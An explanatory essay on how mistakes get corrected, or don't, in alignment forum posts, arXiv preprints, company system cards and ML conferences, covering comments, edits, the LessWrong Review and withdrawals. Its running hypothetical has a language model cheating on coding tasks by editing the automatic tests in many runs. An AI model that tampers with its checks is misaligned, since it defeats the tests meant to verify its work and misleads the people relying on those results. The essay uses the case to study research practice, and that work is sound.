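# How errors are corrected, or not, in alignment forum posts and preprints

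## Where alignment research is published and what a correction has to do

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people actually want, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers publish much of this work outside journals, in forum posts, in articles on AI companies' websites, and in preprints, which are papers put online before or without peer review. Few of these places have an editor who can retract a work or publish a reply beside it. Whether a mistake is corrected depends largely on who notices it and what that person does next.

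Suppose a researcher gives a language model 500 programming tasks, each with automatic tests that the finished code has to pass. In 200 of the 500 runs, the model cheats by editing the tests. The researcher adds a sentence to the instructions telling the model not to edit the tests, then repeats the 500 runs. The counting script finds 40 cases of cheating, and the researcher writes a forum post claiming that one sentence of warning cuts cheating from 40% to 8%. But the script has a bug that makes it count any run that hits the time limit as clean. No runs hit the limit in the first batch, but 120 did in the second, and in 115 of those the model had already edited the tests. The true count is 155, or 31%, so the warning helps somewhat, but much less than the post claims.

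Five years later, an engineer has to decide whether a product needs a separate monitor to catch this kind of cheating or whether a line in the instructions is enough. To keep the engineer from relying on the 8% figure, someone would have to open the logs and find the bug before then. The finding would have to appear where readers of the post will see it. It would also have to reach people who never open the post because they saw the figure in a survey or a talk, and the engineer may well be one of them.

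### The venues

LessWrong, which opened in 2009, is a public discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The EA Forum is a similar site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The forum's posts on AI lean towards strategy, policy and funding. Both sites publish research alongside opinion, announcements and half-formed ideas.

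The Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong, with which it shares a database, and everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's topic page, the LessWrong team launched it on 29 October 2018, after a beta that July, and it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from around 2015. As of 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Other people's submissions were public on LessWrong while they waited up to three days for a decision on whether they fitted the Alignment Forum. The stated procedure included no check of proofs or data.

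The Alignment Forum's founders deliberately chose a forum over a journal. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the 2021 update of the site's guide, the maintainers wrote that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to help researchers work together. They thought a well-designed forum now held more promise because it offers immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review. They also hoped the site, which by then held about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, would become the field's archive and library. Fast posting and voting suit a conversation, but an archive also needs a way to show readers, years later, which posts have turned out to be wrong.

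AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish research on their own blogs, where the company alone decides what to publish and what to amend. arXiv is a free preprint server whose moderators screen submissions for topic and form but do not review them for correctness. The formal outlets are mostly machine-learning conferences, especially ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which send each submission to expert reviewers. The same work often appears in several of these places, as a blog post, a preprint, a conference paper and a forum thread about all three, so a single error can require corrections to several copies.

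### How much of the work is informal

There seems to be no count of how much alignment research appears only informally. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, with a collection of the field's output sorted by source. It includes 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, 707 alignment papers on arXiv, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, and 372 full-length manuscripts that were not on arXiv.

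The ratio of three forum posts to every arXiv paper is less informative than it looks, because a post may be a two-paragraph question or the announcement of a paper already counted under arXiv, and the team did not report how many posts had no formal counterpart. The blog total includes everything on each blog, including 278 items from Qualia Computing, which is mostly about consciousness. The team also found that theoretical research tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied research to arXiv, which is probably more useful to know. The data are from 2022, but if the pattern still holds, the arguments that can't be settled by rerunning an experiment are concentrated on a forum where no editor oversees them.

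Other counts cover only formal publications. In 2020 Riedel and Deibel built a database of safety research with near-complete coverage of about 360 traditionally formatted works that safety organisations had produced since 2016. Their analysis excluded blog posts. They noticed a drop in technical papers in 2020 and considered several explanations, including a move to blogs, but did not think their data strongly supported any of them.

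A 2026 count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three big conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 as AI safety, with the share rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not yet including that year's NeurIPS. The reviewed part of the field is growing very fast, but it is lopsided. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has 657 papers, while control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is working against its users, has nine. The count's stated limitations note that preprints, reports and blog posts are a large part of safety work that it doesn't cover, and mention forum posts only as a possible extension.

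Even the formal total depends heavily on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that a broad academic corpus contains about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. The conference count includes 215 papers from 2019 to 2023. Because these totals differ so widely, any percentage for the share of research published informally would be a guess. There is good evidence that the share is large, but nobody has shown how large.

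### The vocabulary of correction

The terms for dealing with a false result come from journals. Peer review is the assessment of a work by other experts, organised by an editor or a conference. *An alignment journal coming soon*, written by the journal's founders, calls peer review a public good in short supply, because individual reviewers have little incentive to do it, and says it is particularly fragmented in alignment. Once a journal accepts a paper, it publishes a version of record, the fixed, citable text that it treats as definitive. A correction notice needs a stable text to refer to.

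An erratum is a published notice that corrects a specific error without withdrawing the rest of the work. Some publishers use the word only for errors they introduced themselves and call the correction of an author's error a corrigendum. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a published work. A formal rebuttal is a reviewed critique that the same venue publishes and links to the work it answers. An expression of concern is an interim measure. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends one when a credible complaint will take several months to resolve, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

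*Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets out how medical journals should correct errors. The journal publishes a notice that lists the changes and cites the original. It also posts a new version with the date of each change, archives the old versions, and marks them to show readers that a newer version exists.

Under those rules, retraction with republication looks like the closest fit for the cheating experiment. A miscalculation that leaves the direction and implications of a result intact calls for a correction, while an error that invalidates the conclusions may call for retraction. If an honest mistake changes the results in a major way but the underlying science still looks valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish a repaired version after further review. In the example, the warning still reduces cheating,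 so the direction survives, but a fall from 40% to 31% would hardly persuade anyone to do without a monitor. A forum author with the same bug has to improvise an equivalent using edits and comments.

### Detection, attachment, propagation

A correction has three steps. In detection, someone finds the error. In attachment, someone links the correction to the original, so that a reader who opens either one sees the other. In propagation, later users of the claim learn of the correction, wherever they found the claim. A venue can be good at one step and very bad at another, so it helps to assess them separately.

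Detection most often fails because nobody looks. Finding the bug requires the logs, which the researcher may not have posted, and perhaps a day of work. Detection can also produce a wrong correction. Suppose a reader recounts the first batch incorrectly and reports that the model cheated in 44% of runs instead of 40%. The author puts a note at the top of the post, and two surveys update their figures. Attachment and propagation have both worked, but the correction is wrong. The 8% figure remains unchanged and now looks better checked than before.

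Now suppose a student finds the real bug while trying to reuse the script. The student tells a supervisor, mentions it at a workshop, and writes a separate post that doesn't link to the first. Within a year, most people who work on test-tampering know to ignore the 8%. The engineer, who is outside that group, finds the original post through a search engine and sees its high vote score. The error was detected and word of it spread among insiders, but no correction is attached to the post.

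Some indirect evidence suggests that alignment critiques are not reliably attached to the works they criticise. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, a yearly survey of the field, explains on its *Methodology* page that its compilers looked for critiques of the work they covered in 2025 through links between LessWrong posts, Google Scholar's lists of citing papers, a commercial link-tracking tool, links they had already collected, and manual searches. They still judged technical critiques "somewhat rare" and their own coverage of them probably very poor. Such a search cannot easily distinguish critiques that were never written from critiques that are hard to find, so it does not measure how common either is. But the compilers would not have needed so many ways of searching if critiques reliably appeared alongside the works they criticise.

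In the last version of the story, the author hears about the bug within a week and puts a clear note at the top of the post. By then a survey has printed the 8%, a lecturer has put it on a slide, and a later paper, the one the engineer reads, has cited the survey. Journals have the same problem, even though they can issue formal notices. The US standards body NISO warns in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) that unclear and inconsistent display of a work's retracted status may contribute to its continued uncritical use.

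Some of the later users are now AI systems. A language model is first trained on a pretraining corpus, an enormous body of text that may contain the post, the survey and the student's critique as separate documents with nothing to connect them. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and write up alignment research with little human direction, also search the literature. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four "librarian" agents searched earlier work and condensed each method into a short recipe before the research agents proposed anything.

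### Four kinds of faulty claim

The fault discussed so far is a bug, which is the easy case because everyone who sees the logs will agree about it. Much of what goes wrong in a research literature isn't a bug, and the wrong remedy can do its own harm. Fanelli, Ioannidis and Goodman made a version of this point about journals, as summarised in *A new taxonomy of retractions and corrections* (2018), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors. They thought existing practice gave authors and editors too little incentive to amend their papers, and proposed a larger set of notices, each for a distinct problem.

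A plain error is a statement that was false when the author made it and that the author could have known was false, such as a miscount, a broken proof, or a misquoted source. The remedy is to fix it, say that it was fixed, and withdraw the conclusion if it no longer follows.

The error in an overstated result is harder to locate. Suppose the script had worked and 8% was right, but the post was titled "Warnings stop language models from cheating" when the researcher had tested only one model on one set of tasks. There is no wrong number to replace, and the author can defend every sentence in the body even though most readers take away the title. The correction has to narrow the claim, especially in the title and summary, because other people repeat those parts.

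Suppose the post also argues that a model which obeys a one-line rule has understood the rule, so more capable models will obey more demanding ones. Some readers find this persuasive, and others think it confuses obedience with understanding. An erratum would be inappropriate here because it would let one side declare the dispute closed. ICMJE makes the same distinction: "Matters of debate and evolving science and methods are not errors." It sends such matters to letters, online discussion or new papers. Later readers need to be able to find the best objection and the best reply from the page that contains the argument. But people disagree about which faults are matters of debate. A critic may see a plain error where the author sees a difference of opinion, and with no editor to rule on it, both descriptions can circulate for years.

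An outdated result was true when it was published. The warning may have cut cheating to 8% in that year's model but do nothing for its successors. The author has nothing to retract, but the post needs a date, the name of the model, and a pointer to newer work. Alignment research is especially prone to outdated results because the systems under study change so quickly, and no one in particular has the job of adding the pointer. For example, the Alignment Forum's own guide recommends four series of posts to newcomers, and commenters pointed out that the list had aged and had nothing on interpretability. Someone replied that they agreed and would use any replacement paragraph sent in, but the list still has the same four entries.

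## How errors are handled on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

No one on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum has the job of deciding whether a post is wrong. Readers can comment and vote, authors can edit, and once a year users review older posts. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, so the two sites mostly rely on the same features. LessWrong's FAQ, which dates from 2019 and has been updated since, explains how to publish, vote and moderate, but has no entry on how to retract a post.

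### Comments and votes

Readers probably catch most errors in the comments. Anyone with an account can reply within minutes of publication, and the reply stays under the post, so a comment that points out an error also attaches the correction to the post. In the cheating example, the student who wrote a separate post would have done more good by leaving a two-sentence comment on the original.

A comment pointing out an error leaves the post itself unchanged, and many readers never scroll down to the comments. Some read posts only by email. LessWrong's moderators pick about three "curated" posts a week and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 there were more than 30,000 subscribers, and over half typically opened the email. The FAQ describes no way to send them a correction.

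Late comments are at a further disadvantage. A reader complained under the FAQ that the site shows the highest-scoring comments first, so early comments keep collecting votes and later ones go unnoticed. Someone replied that they thought the team had already changed this. If the problem remains, it especially affects corrections of technical errors, which usually arrive after the first opinions because checking the work, such as recounting 500 logs, takes time.

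Authors can also remove criticism. A user with more than 50 karma, the site's vote score, can moderate comments on their own personal posts, and one with more than 2,000 can also do so on their posts that moderators have promoted to the front page. They can delete a comment with or without a public notice, delete a whole thread without a trace, or ban someone from commenting. In the discussion under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, one objector called a public log of all such actions the minimum acceptable safeguard. LessWrong now has a log, but the FAQ still doesn't mention it, although another reader who suggested linking to it there was told the link would appear shortly. It is unknown how often authors use these powers against accurate criticism.

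Karma is a poor guide to accuracy, and the team doesn't present it as one. In the FAQ, the team asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, and users with more karma have more powerful votes. Alignment Forum members' votes also count toward a second score, which is probably a better signal because the membership is small and selected. Still, a member might upvote the cheating post for asking a good question, and the upvote would remain after the bug became known. Since the front page ranks posts by karma and age, votes mainly spread the original claim. Experiments on vote herding suggest that early votes may also sway later ones.

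In 2022 the team added a separate agree/disagree vote for comments. This helps with corrections because readers can see how many people agree with a comment that points out an error. The FAQ describes no equivalent for posts.

### Edits and retractions

A note from the author at the top of the post is the best correction these sites offer, since everyone who opens the page afterwards will see it, but adding one is entirely up to the author. According to the FAQ, moderators who fix something in another person's post leave a comment saying so, but the FAQ has no such rule for authors. LessWrong stores old revisions, which the FAQ mentions as a way to recover lost drafts. This falls well short of the dated, public version history that ICMJE recommends to medical journals. If the researcher silently changed 8% to 31%, the student's comment below would seem to describe an error that was never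 there.

Even a willing author may not make the edit. A reader pointed out that the FAQ's first sentence is missing a word, and the word is still missing. The error is harmless, but the failure is the same as with the moderation log. In both cases, someone reported the error accurately and on the right page, but the text has not changed.

Comments have a built-in retraction feature. *Forum update*, an announcement from the EA Forum's team, explains that retracting a comment strikes through the text but leaves it legible, and that the user can undo the retraction. The team said it might also build alerts for people who had replied to a comment that its author later retracted. LessWrong adds a label saying that the author no longer endorses the comment. Under *LW Update 2018-12-06* (2018), a suggestion about where to display some guidelines has this label, but nothing in the label indicates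 what was wrong with the suggestion. The retraction stays attached to the comment, so nobody can read the comment without seeing its status. But the research is in the posts, and an author who wants to mark a post the same way has to improvise, for example by adding "retracted" to the title.

Some writers keep a list of their errors instead. Scott Alexander, an early LessWrong contributor, has a *Mistakes* page on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It lists posts where he was fundamentally wrong about a major part and someone argued this convincingly. It leaves out spelling mistakes and failed predictions. An entry numbered 57 dates from December 2023. Alexander offers the page to help readers judge his credibility, and it suits that purpose well. But a reader who finds one of the listed posts through a search engine needs the correction on the post itself.

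### Links back and topic pages

If a critic writes a separate post that links to the original, LessWrong and the EA Forum automatically list the critic's post at the bottom of the original. Many journals had no equivalent to these "pingbacks" for most of their history. In *Feature suggestion*, a user asked for notifications when someone links to their post. A member of the team wanted to add them as soon as possible, and a couple of years later another user asked whether they existed yet.

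The pingback list is less useful for a popular post. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, shows more than 40 pingbacks under the FAQ, and well over half of them are monthly welcome threads. Each entry has a title, a date and a score, and the list is sorted by score, highest first. A post refuting the FAQ would look like any other entry, and would appear near the bottom if it had few votes. The list also leaves out any criticism that describes the claim without linking to the post.

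Topic pages collect posts under a subject tag, so they can bring an original and its critique together even when neither links to the other. LessWrong's page on its annual Review is typical, and lists each post's author, date, score, number of comments and reading time. A reader who goes through the whole list might work out which posts answer which. This is perhaps most useful for long disputes spread over many posts, like the one about coherence theorems. Topic pages help little with plain errors, because the listing has no field for whether a post's claims still hold.

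### The annual Review

The LessWrong Review is the only time the site sets out to re-examine old posts. *The LessWrong 2019 Review* gives part of the reason for doing this: scores don't distinguish posts that people upvote because everyone agrees they are true and important from posts that people upvote for other reasons.

The annual Review starts each December and covers posts from the previous calendar year, so the 2023 Review began in December 2024. Users nominate posts with preliminary votes. For several weeks anyone can write reviews, using a button on the post's page, and then a final vote ranks the posts. A post from January 2023 would have waited almost two years for its review. By then other people may have built on it, although the delay lets reviewers ask whether an idea turned out to be useful.

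Voters spend points, and strong votes cost disproportionately more. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10, and strength 9 costs 45. The announcement correctly called this quadratic, since a vote of strength n costs n(n+1)/2 points, but a commenter mistakenly objected that it isn't.

In the first Review, the organisers hid authors' names and randomised the order of posts. By the 2023 edition they cared more about helping people sort through the material, and one of them asked whether hiding names was still worthwhile, since voters learn who wrote a post as soon as they open it.

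Users nominated 291 posts in the 2021 Review and 339 in the 2022 Review, according to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. For the most recent edition, *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 94 people wrote reviews, 196 posts received at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 earned a place in the site's "Best of LessWrong". That is a lot of volunteer effort, but it goes to posts that people already liked enough to nominate. An obscure post with a faulty script would probably never be reviewed, even if an influential survey cited it.

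The reviews may not change many minds either. The organiser who reported the results praised Zack Davis, the reviewer readers disagreed with most, because at least one of Davis's reviews had influenced the organiser's own vote, "which not many reviews accomplished". This is one voter's impression, though the organiser had presumably read many reviews.

The Review has a way to spread corrections that the other features lack. When the site recommends a winning post in a "Spotlight" box, it shows a line from a review beside it. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* urges people whose reviews scored 10 karma or more to polish their first line for this purpose, and to write short reviews that link to any response published elsewhere. A caveat can thus reach people who never open the comments, if the site shows that line rather than a compliment. There seems to be no count of how many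 authors revised a post because of a review.

### One retraction, followed through

A partial retraction from 2016 is about American factories, not AI, but it makes a good test because the author was prompt and willing. In *Industry Matters*, published on 19 November 2016, Sarah Constantin argued that freer trade and poor competitiveness, not automation, had cost the United States its manufacturing jobs. One section was headed "Trade caused manufacturing job loss".

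Four days later, in *Industry Matters 2*, Constantin (2016) withdrew the claim that trade explained most of the losses, having found no analysis in the economic literature that attributed a majority to it. David Autor had attributed 21% of the decline from 1990 to 2007 to trade with China. Researchers at Ball State University put trade's share at 13.4% for 2000 to 2010, and Justin Pierce and Peter Schott's comparison of more and less exposed industries accounted for about 29% of the drop from 2000 to 2006. The correction is extremely well written, and it also states which claims survived, mainly that something unusual had happened after 2000, when factory employment collapsed and productivity growth slowed.

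It is harder to tell who found the error. Constantin credited "useful comments" without naming anyone. The LessWrong entry for *Industry Matters* has two comments, both critical. One points out that improvements in the quality of goods make productivity hard to measure. The other objects that the essay ignores ordinary ups and downs in output, and calls the whole argument a castle in the air. Neither mentions the share of jobs lost to trade, so the comments that identified the error were probably posted elsewhere, perhaps on the blog.

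The retraction's title and opening point readers to the original post, but the copy of that post on Constantin's GitHub-hosted blog has no retraction notice and still blames trade. Someone who finds that copy through a search engine won't learn from it that the claim was withdrawn.

The retraction also exists in two versions. In the LessWrong copy of *Industry Matters 2*, manufacturing output and productivity "continue to grow today". In the blog copy, they are slowing down, and "there is also stagnation". Constantin presumably revised one copy after posting the other, but neither has a note of the change. Depending on the copy, a reader could accurately quote the retraction as saying that American manufacturing was stagnating or that it was still growing.

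The annual Review never covered any of this earlier work because it began with posts from 2018. One of its organisers once suggested a ten-year review for older work.

### The attempt to review alignment posts from 2021

In January 2023 a member of the LessWrong team tried to make the Review more like peer review for alignment. Many people in the field had said they wanted more of a review process. The team member hesitated to set up anything official, partly for lack of time and partly because alignment researchers don't yet agree on what good work looks like. The Review could serve as a trial and a stopgap. Users had already nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and the team member asked researchers to review them in some depth, starting with the ten that Alignment Forum voters ranked highest. The team member expected people to read most of those for years and thought they might base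 new research on them.

One of the researchers named as wanting more review replied that this wasn't quite right. They thought much alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them, but they doubted that reviewers would do better than the authors. They expected the reviews to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing. They would have found discussion of the details useful, but thought commenters on the two forums weren't very good at it. Typical commenters also didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper. A second researcher the organiser had named agreed that reviewers would need to be more competent than the authors.

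Someone pointed out that reviewers can help even if they make as many mistakes as authors, as long as the mistakes are different. This seems right, and it is the basic reason to have someone else check one's work. The first researcher accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. The disagreement was now about how a particular group of reviewers would perform, and it could have been settled by collecting their reviews and counting the errors they found.

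The extra work of reviewing in public may explain more. The same researcher did write detailed technical reviews, but mostly of papers, and sent them privately to the authors. They said that making one public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because it would have to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. A member of the LessWrong team likewise noted that some posts had been checked in detail in a private document before publication. More checking therefore happens than the forum pages show, and later readers can't tell from them which posts were checked.

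Other commenters proposed designs, including structured reviews with required sections, a ranking based on reviewers' ratings, and a journal with paid reviewers. The organiser admitted in the discussion to neglecting the Alignment Forum's design for quite a while. Two weeks after the call, the team announced highlights and prizes from that year's reviews. The general Review has continued every year since, but the call does not seem to have led to a separate process for alignment posts.

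### Whether this beats peer review

Some researchers think the forums already work better than journals. One who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong called the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". On this view, experts discuss journal articles in private, while comments on a post are public from the first hour, so readers get far more of the analysis for the time spent. Another alignment researcher, who works on neuroscience, reported that scientists with peer-reviewed papers sometimes said nobody outside their close collaborators and the referees had ever read their paper so carefully. In alignment, established venues also have few expert reviewers, and people regard a four-month turnaround as good.

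Critics reply that attention on a forum can't replace expertise. One wrote on the EA Forum that most voters know little about a given post's subject, and that most votes arrive before anyone has checked the post thoroughly. If nobody catches a serious mistake straight away, almost nobody will see the correction. Popular posts may get dozens of comments, while a technical post with a small audience may get none. A journal editor has to find two or three qualified reviewers for every paper that goes to review, even if it interests few people. Those reviewers are usually anonymous, which matters in a small field where the author may be a friend or a future employer. Unlike commenters, they can also hold up publication until the author fixes a problem.

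One essay on the EA Forum's reliance on blog posts cited evidence that peer review works. In a survey by Mark Ware, 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review was unnecessary, and 89% said it had improved their last published paper, either by improving the presentation or by correcting scientific errors. Li and Agha (2015) found that grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers submitted to four leading economics journals drew more citations when referees had recommended them more strongly.

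This is decent evidence that reviewers can recognise work that other researchers will value, but much weaker evidence that they catch errors. A paper can be highly cited and wrong, and grant reviewers judge proposals before there are any results to check. The survey is the most relevant evidence, but its 89% figure covers better wording as well as corrected science, and the respondents had made their careers within the system they were judging.

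The forum's defenders offer even less evidence. One predicted, without giving data, that work on the EA Forum would replicate better than peer-reviewed research. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter linked to several articles arguing that peer review is failing, then conceded having searched specifically for articles with that conclusion. Even if peer review is failing, it doesn't follow that forum comments catch more errors.

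Both camps ought to take one outside complaint seriously. A commenter showed forum posts to people working in machine learning, and some of them said the posts weren't tied closely enough to code or mathematics for them to judge, or even to call wrong. Neither referees nor commenters can find an error in a claim that vague, though a referee can send it back. An author can also use both kinds of review by posting a draft on the forum, incorporating the comments, and then submitting it to a conference.

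### How often criticism leads to a correction

The most useful figure would be the share of valid criticisms that lead an author to change a post, but nobody seems to have measured it, either for the forums in general or for alignment posts in particular.

The nearest thing to a correction rate comes from an informal check by a LessWrong user during an argument, after someone asked where the site's errata were. The user offered Constantin's retraction and a couple of other examples, then picked six of Eliezer Yudkowsky's founding essays at random and looked for a substantial objection in the comments on each. Three had little substantial disagreement. Of the objections to the other three, the user judged one fairly weak, one reasonable but almost ignored, and one probably right about a side issue. The user reported no resulting corrections. Six essays are too few to establish a rate, especially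 when someone taking a side in the argument decided which objections counted. The essays are also mostly philosophy.

A better study looks feasible. LessWrong lets people download its posts and comments through a public interface, though a team member warned that assembling all the comments would be a hassle. Researchers would need to find the posts whose authors added a correction. They would also need to decide whether the critic was right about each criticized post left unchanged, which would be harder.

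## How errors are handled by preprint servers, conferences and journals

Preprint servers keep a much better record of changes than LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. If the researcher in the cheating example had put the work on arXiv and later changed 8% to 31%, the old version would have stayed public with its date, and the student who reported the bug could have pointed to that version.

### Versions and withdrawals on arXiv

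An author who finds an error in an arXiv paper can replace or withdraw the paper. A replacement becomes version 2, and ordinary links to the paper open that version. Version 1 stays available from a list on the same page. arXiv's guide, *Submission Version Availability*, describes every public version as a permanent part of the scientific record and lets authors append an erratum or correct the text.

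The system is a response to the problems caused by overwriting papers. arXiv's founder, Ginsparg, explains in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that when authors could update a paper in place, new material could carry an old date, and a citation could point to a passage that was no longer there. Ginsparg's impression, which is not a measurement, is that authors typically correct the arXiv copy straight away, even after a journal has published the paper, because they know how many people read it there.

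arXiv is weaker at explaining changes than at preserving them. Authors can describe a revision in a "Comments" field, but the guide presents this as an option. Someone who came to version 2 of the cheating paper from a survey might see 31%, with no sign that it used to be 8%, and conclude that the survey had misquoted it. People who have already downloaded version 1 have no particular reason to look again. arXiv's daily emails also leave out revisions after version 5, according to *To replace an article*, though few corrections should need that many.

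An author who no longer stands behind an arXiv paper can withdraw it. *Withdrawing an article* requires the author to give a specific reason. arXiv then creates a new version that displays the reason and has no paper to download. Earlier versions remain readable in full, below a banner announcing the withdrawal. This is close to a journal's retraction notice, except that the author normally decides whether to withdraw the paper.

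The banner is on the web page, though, and people share PDFs. bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, adds a "Withdrawn" watermark to the PDF of every earlier version, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). Since August 2023 it has also put the word at the start of the title, so that people who find the paper through a search engine or index can see its status. arXiv's instructions mention neither measure.

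arXiv's moderators can act without the author, but they seldom do. Ginsparg put the retractions and corrections that moderators had brought about at less than 0.1% of submissions, and said that readers were usually the ones who noticed a problem. Under the current policy, arXiv may withdraw a paper that breaks its rules or note a concern in the Comments field. An honest mistake breaks no rule.

arXiv has recently become stricter about carelessness. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported, if there is "incontrovertible evidence" such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. This may discourage some bad papers, but it wouldn't have caught a script that counts timeouts as clean runs.

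Relying on authors to withdraw their own preprints can fail, as a case about AI and science showed. In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics posted a preprint about a large company that had given its scientists an AI tool. The main result was a 44% increase in the discovery of new materials, according to the EA Forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*. MIT reviewed the work confidentially in early February 2025. In May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. MIT understood that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper. It had told the author to do so, but the author had not, so MIT was now asking arXiv itself.

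The preprint had been public for about six months before readers got an official warning, and MIT's review was under way or finished for more than three of those months. Few faulty preprints have a university and two famous economists working to get them withdrawn. The economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the preprint thanked in a footnote, had raised concerns with the university. They said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already influencing discussions and projections about AI, although no journal had published it.

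Other researchers can post a critique on arXiv as a separate paper. *Policies for specific content types* allows short "comments-on" papers, which must give the original paper's identifier in their title or Comments field. The original authors can post one reply, and both sides continue the argument by updating those two papers. The identifier leads readers from the critique to the original, but readers of the original also need a link to the critique.

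arXiv could have solved this with a comment section, and Ginsparg says its staff considered one in the early years. Users were adamantly against it, and a survey in 2016 with close to 40,000 respondents confirmed that they still were. They valued a site free of drama, and contentious comments would have needed human moderators. The server did experiment with "trackbacks", links from a paper's page to blog posts about it, which are similar to LessWrong's pingbacks.

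### Why authors withdraw preprints

arXiv displays a reason with each withdrawal, so researchers can count the reasons. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with arXiv to build WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn by September 2024. arXiv held about 2.6 million papers at the time, so authors or administrators had withdrawn roughly half a percent of them.

The team used GPT-4, a language model, to sort the explanations into ten categories. To check the results, they labelled 1,620 explanations by hand and found close agreement, with a score of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest category was critical errors of fact or method, with 6,018 cases, or about 40%. Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had been absorbed into another publication. Plagiarism accounted for only 136.

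Many of the critical errors were in mathematical arguments, including false lemmas, gaps the author couldn't close, and wrong assumptions. Others were miscalculations, flawed experiments or misleading figures. One author claimed that an integral diverged, then found that it converged. These are mostly plain errors, and the authors admitted them publicly.

The 6,018 withdrawals are not confirmed errors, because nobody checked whether the authors were right to withdraw. Many of the explanations are also too vague to check. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) later used the dataset to build a test for AI reviewers, but had to discard vague comments, such as one that mentioned only "some mistakes". It also dropped errors that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript, including bugs in code, which left 1,225 cases. That filter would have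 excluded the bug in the cheating experiment, however clearly the author had described it.

Withdrawal rates differ a lot by field. Rao and colleagues report rates of 1.3% for machine learning and 1.5% for computer vision, against 4.7% for combinatorics and 8.0% for differential geometry. All four are well above the 0.5% for arXiv as a whole, which is odd given how large the machine learning and computer vision categories are, so the exact figures are somewhat suspect. If the difference between fields is real, it may be because errors in mathematics are harder to repair, not because mathematicians make more of them. A hole in a proof can invalidate a paper, while a machine-learning author who finds a bug can often rerun the experiment, report a smaller effect and post version 2. WithdrarXiv doesn't include those repairs, which may well be the most common kind of correction on arXiv.

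Plagiarism and other misconduct account for a much larger share of journal retractions than of preprint withdrawals. Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions, suggested in a comment reported by the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that this is because peer review generally removes factual and methodological errors before publication. That may be part of the reason. But a preprint author can withdraw a paper with a short form and one honest sentence, while a journal retraction can look like a judgment on the author's character, so some of the difference could come from journal authors who found an error and said nothing.

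### Company websites and system cards

When an AI company publishes research only on its own website, it holds the only official copy. Companies publish most system cards this way. These documents accompany a new model and describe its abilities, safety tests and known problems. The company can replace a page or PDF at the same address, and an earlier citation will then lead to text that the person citing it never saw.

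A company can handle an error on its website well by adding a dated note to the page, showing the old wording beside the new, and keeping the old file available for download. It can also change a number without telling anyone. A reader who suspects a silent edit might find an earlier copy on the Internet Archive, which saves snapshots of web pages, but most readers have no reason to suspect one. When the company also posts the work on arXiv, that copy has a public history. The blog post is shorter and easier to read, but the company decides how much of its history to show.

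Errors in system cards are also harder to detect. Anyone could run the cheating experiment on their own computer, but a system card often describes tests of a model before its release, with tools and logs that outsiders don't have. Outsiders can notice that two numbers are inconsistent, but usually can't find out which is wrong.

### Conferences

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to correct a paper that passed peer review but turns out to be wrong, and they propose a dedicated track for refutations. These conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance. Nothing can compel authors to withdraw it, and voluntary withdrawal is so unusual that authors tend not to do it even when they acknowledge the mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues also found no way to attach an erratum,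 and almost nowhere for a critic to publish beside the original.

Part of the trouble is that conferences are temporary. Reviewers have a few weeks with a paper, but demonstrating a deep flaw can take much longer, and by then the conference is over.

Critics then have to publish their criticism elsewhere. One researcher found that a new optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a model during training, had beaten the standard one only because the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, explaining that the field wouldn't value a publication about it. Such a post may reach thousands of specialists that week, but someone who finds the optimizer paper two years later is unlikely to see it. Schaeffer and colleagues call this "digital frontier justice". No independent reviewer checks the accusation, so a false one can harm a good researcher, and researchers who wrote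 a bad paper can dismiss a true one because their paper passed peer review and the criticism didn't.

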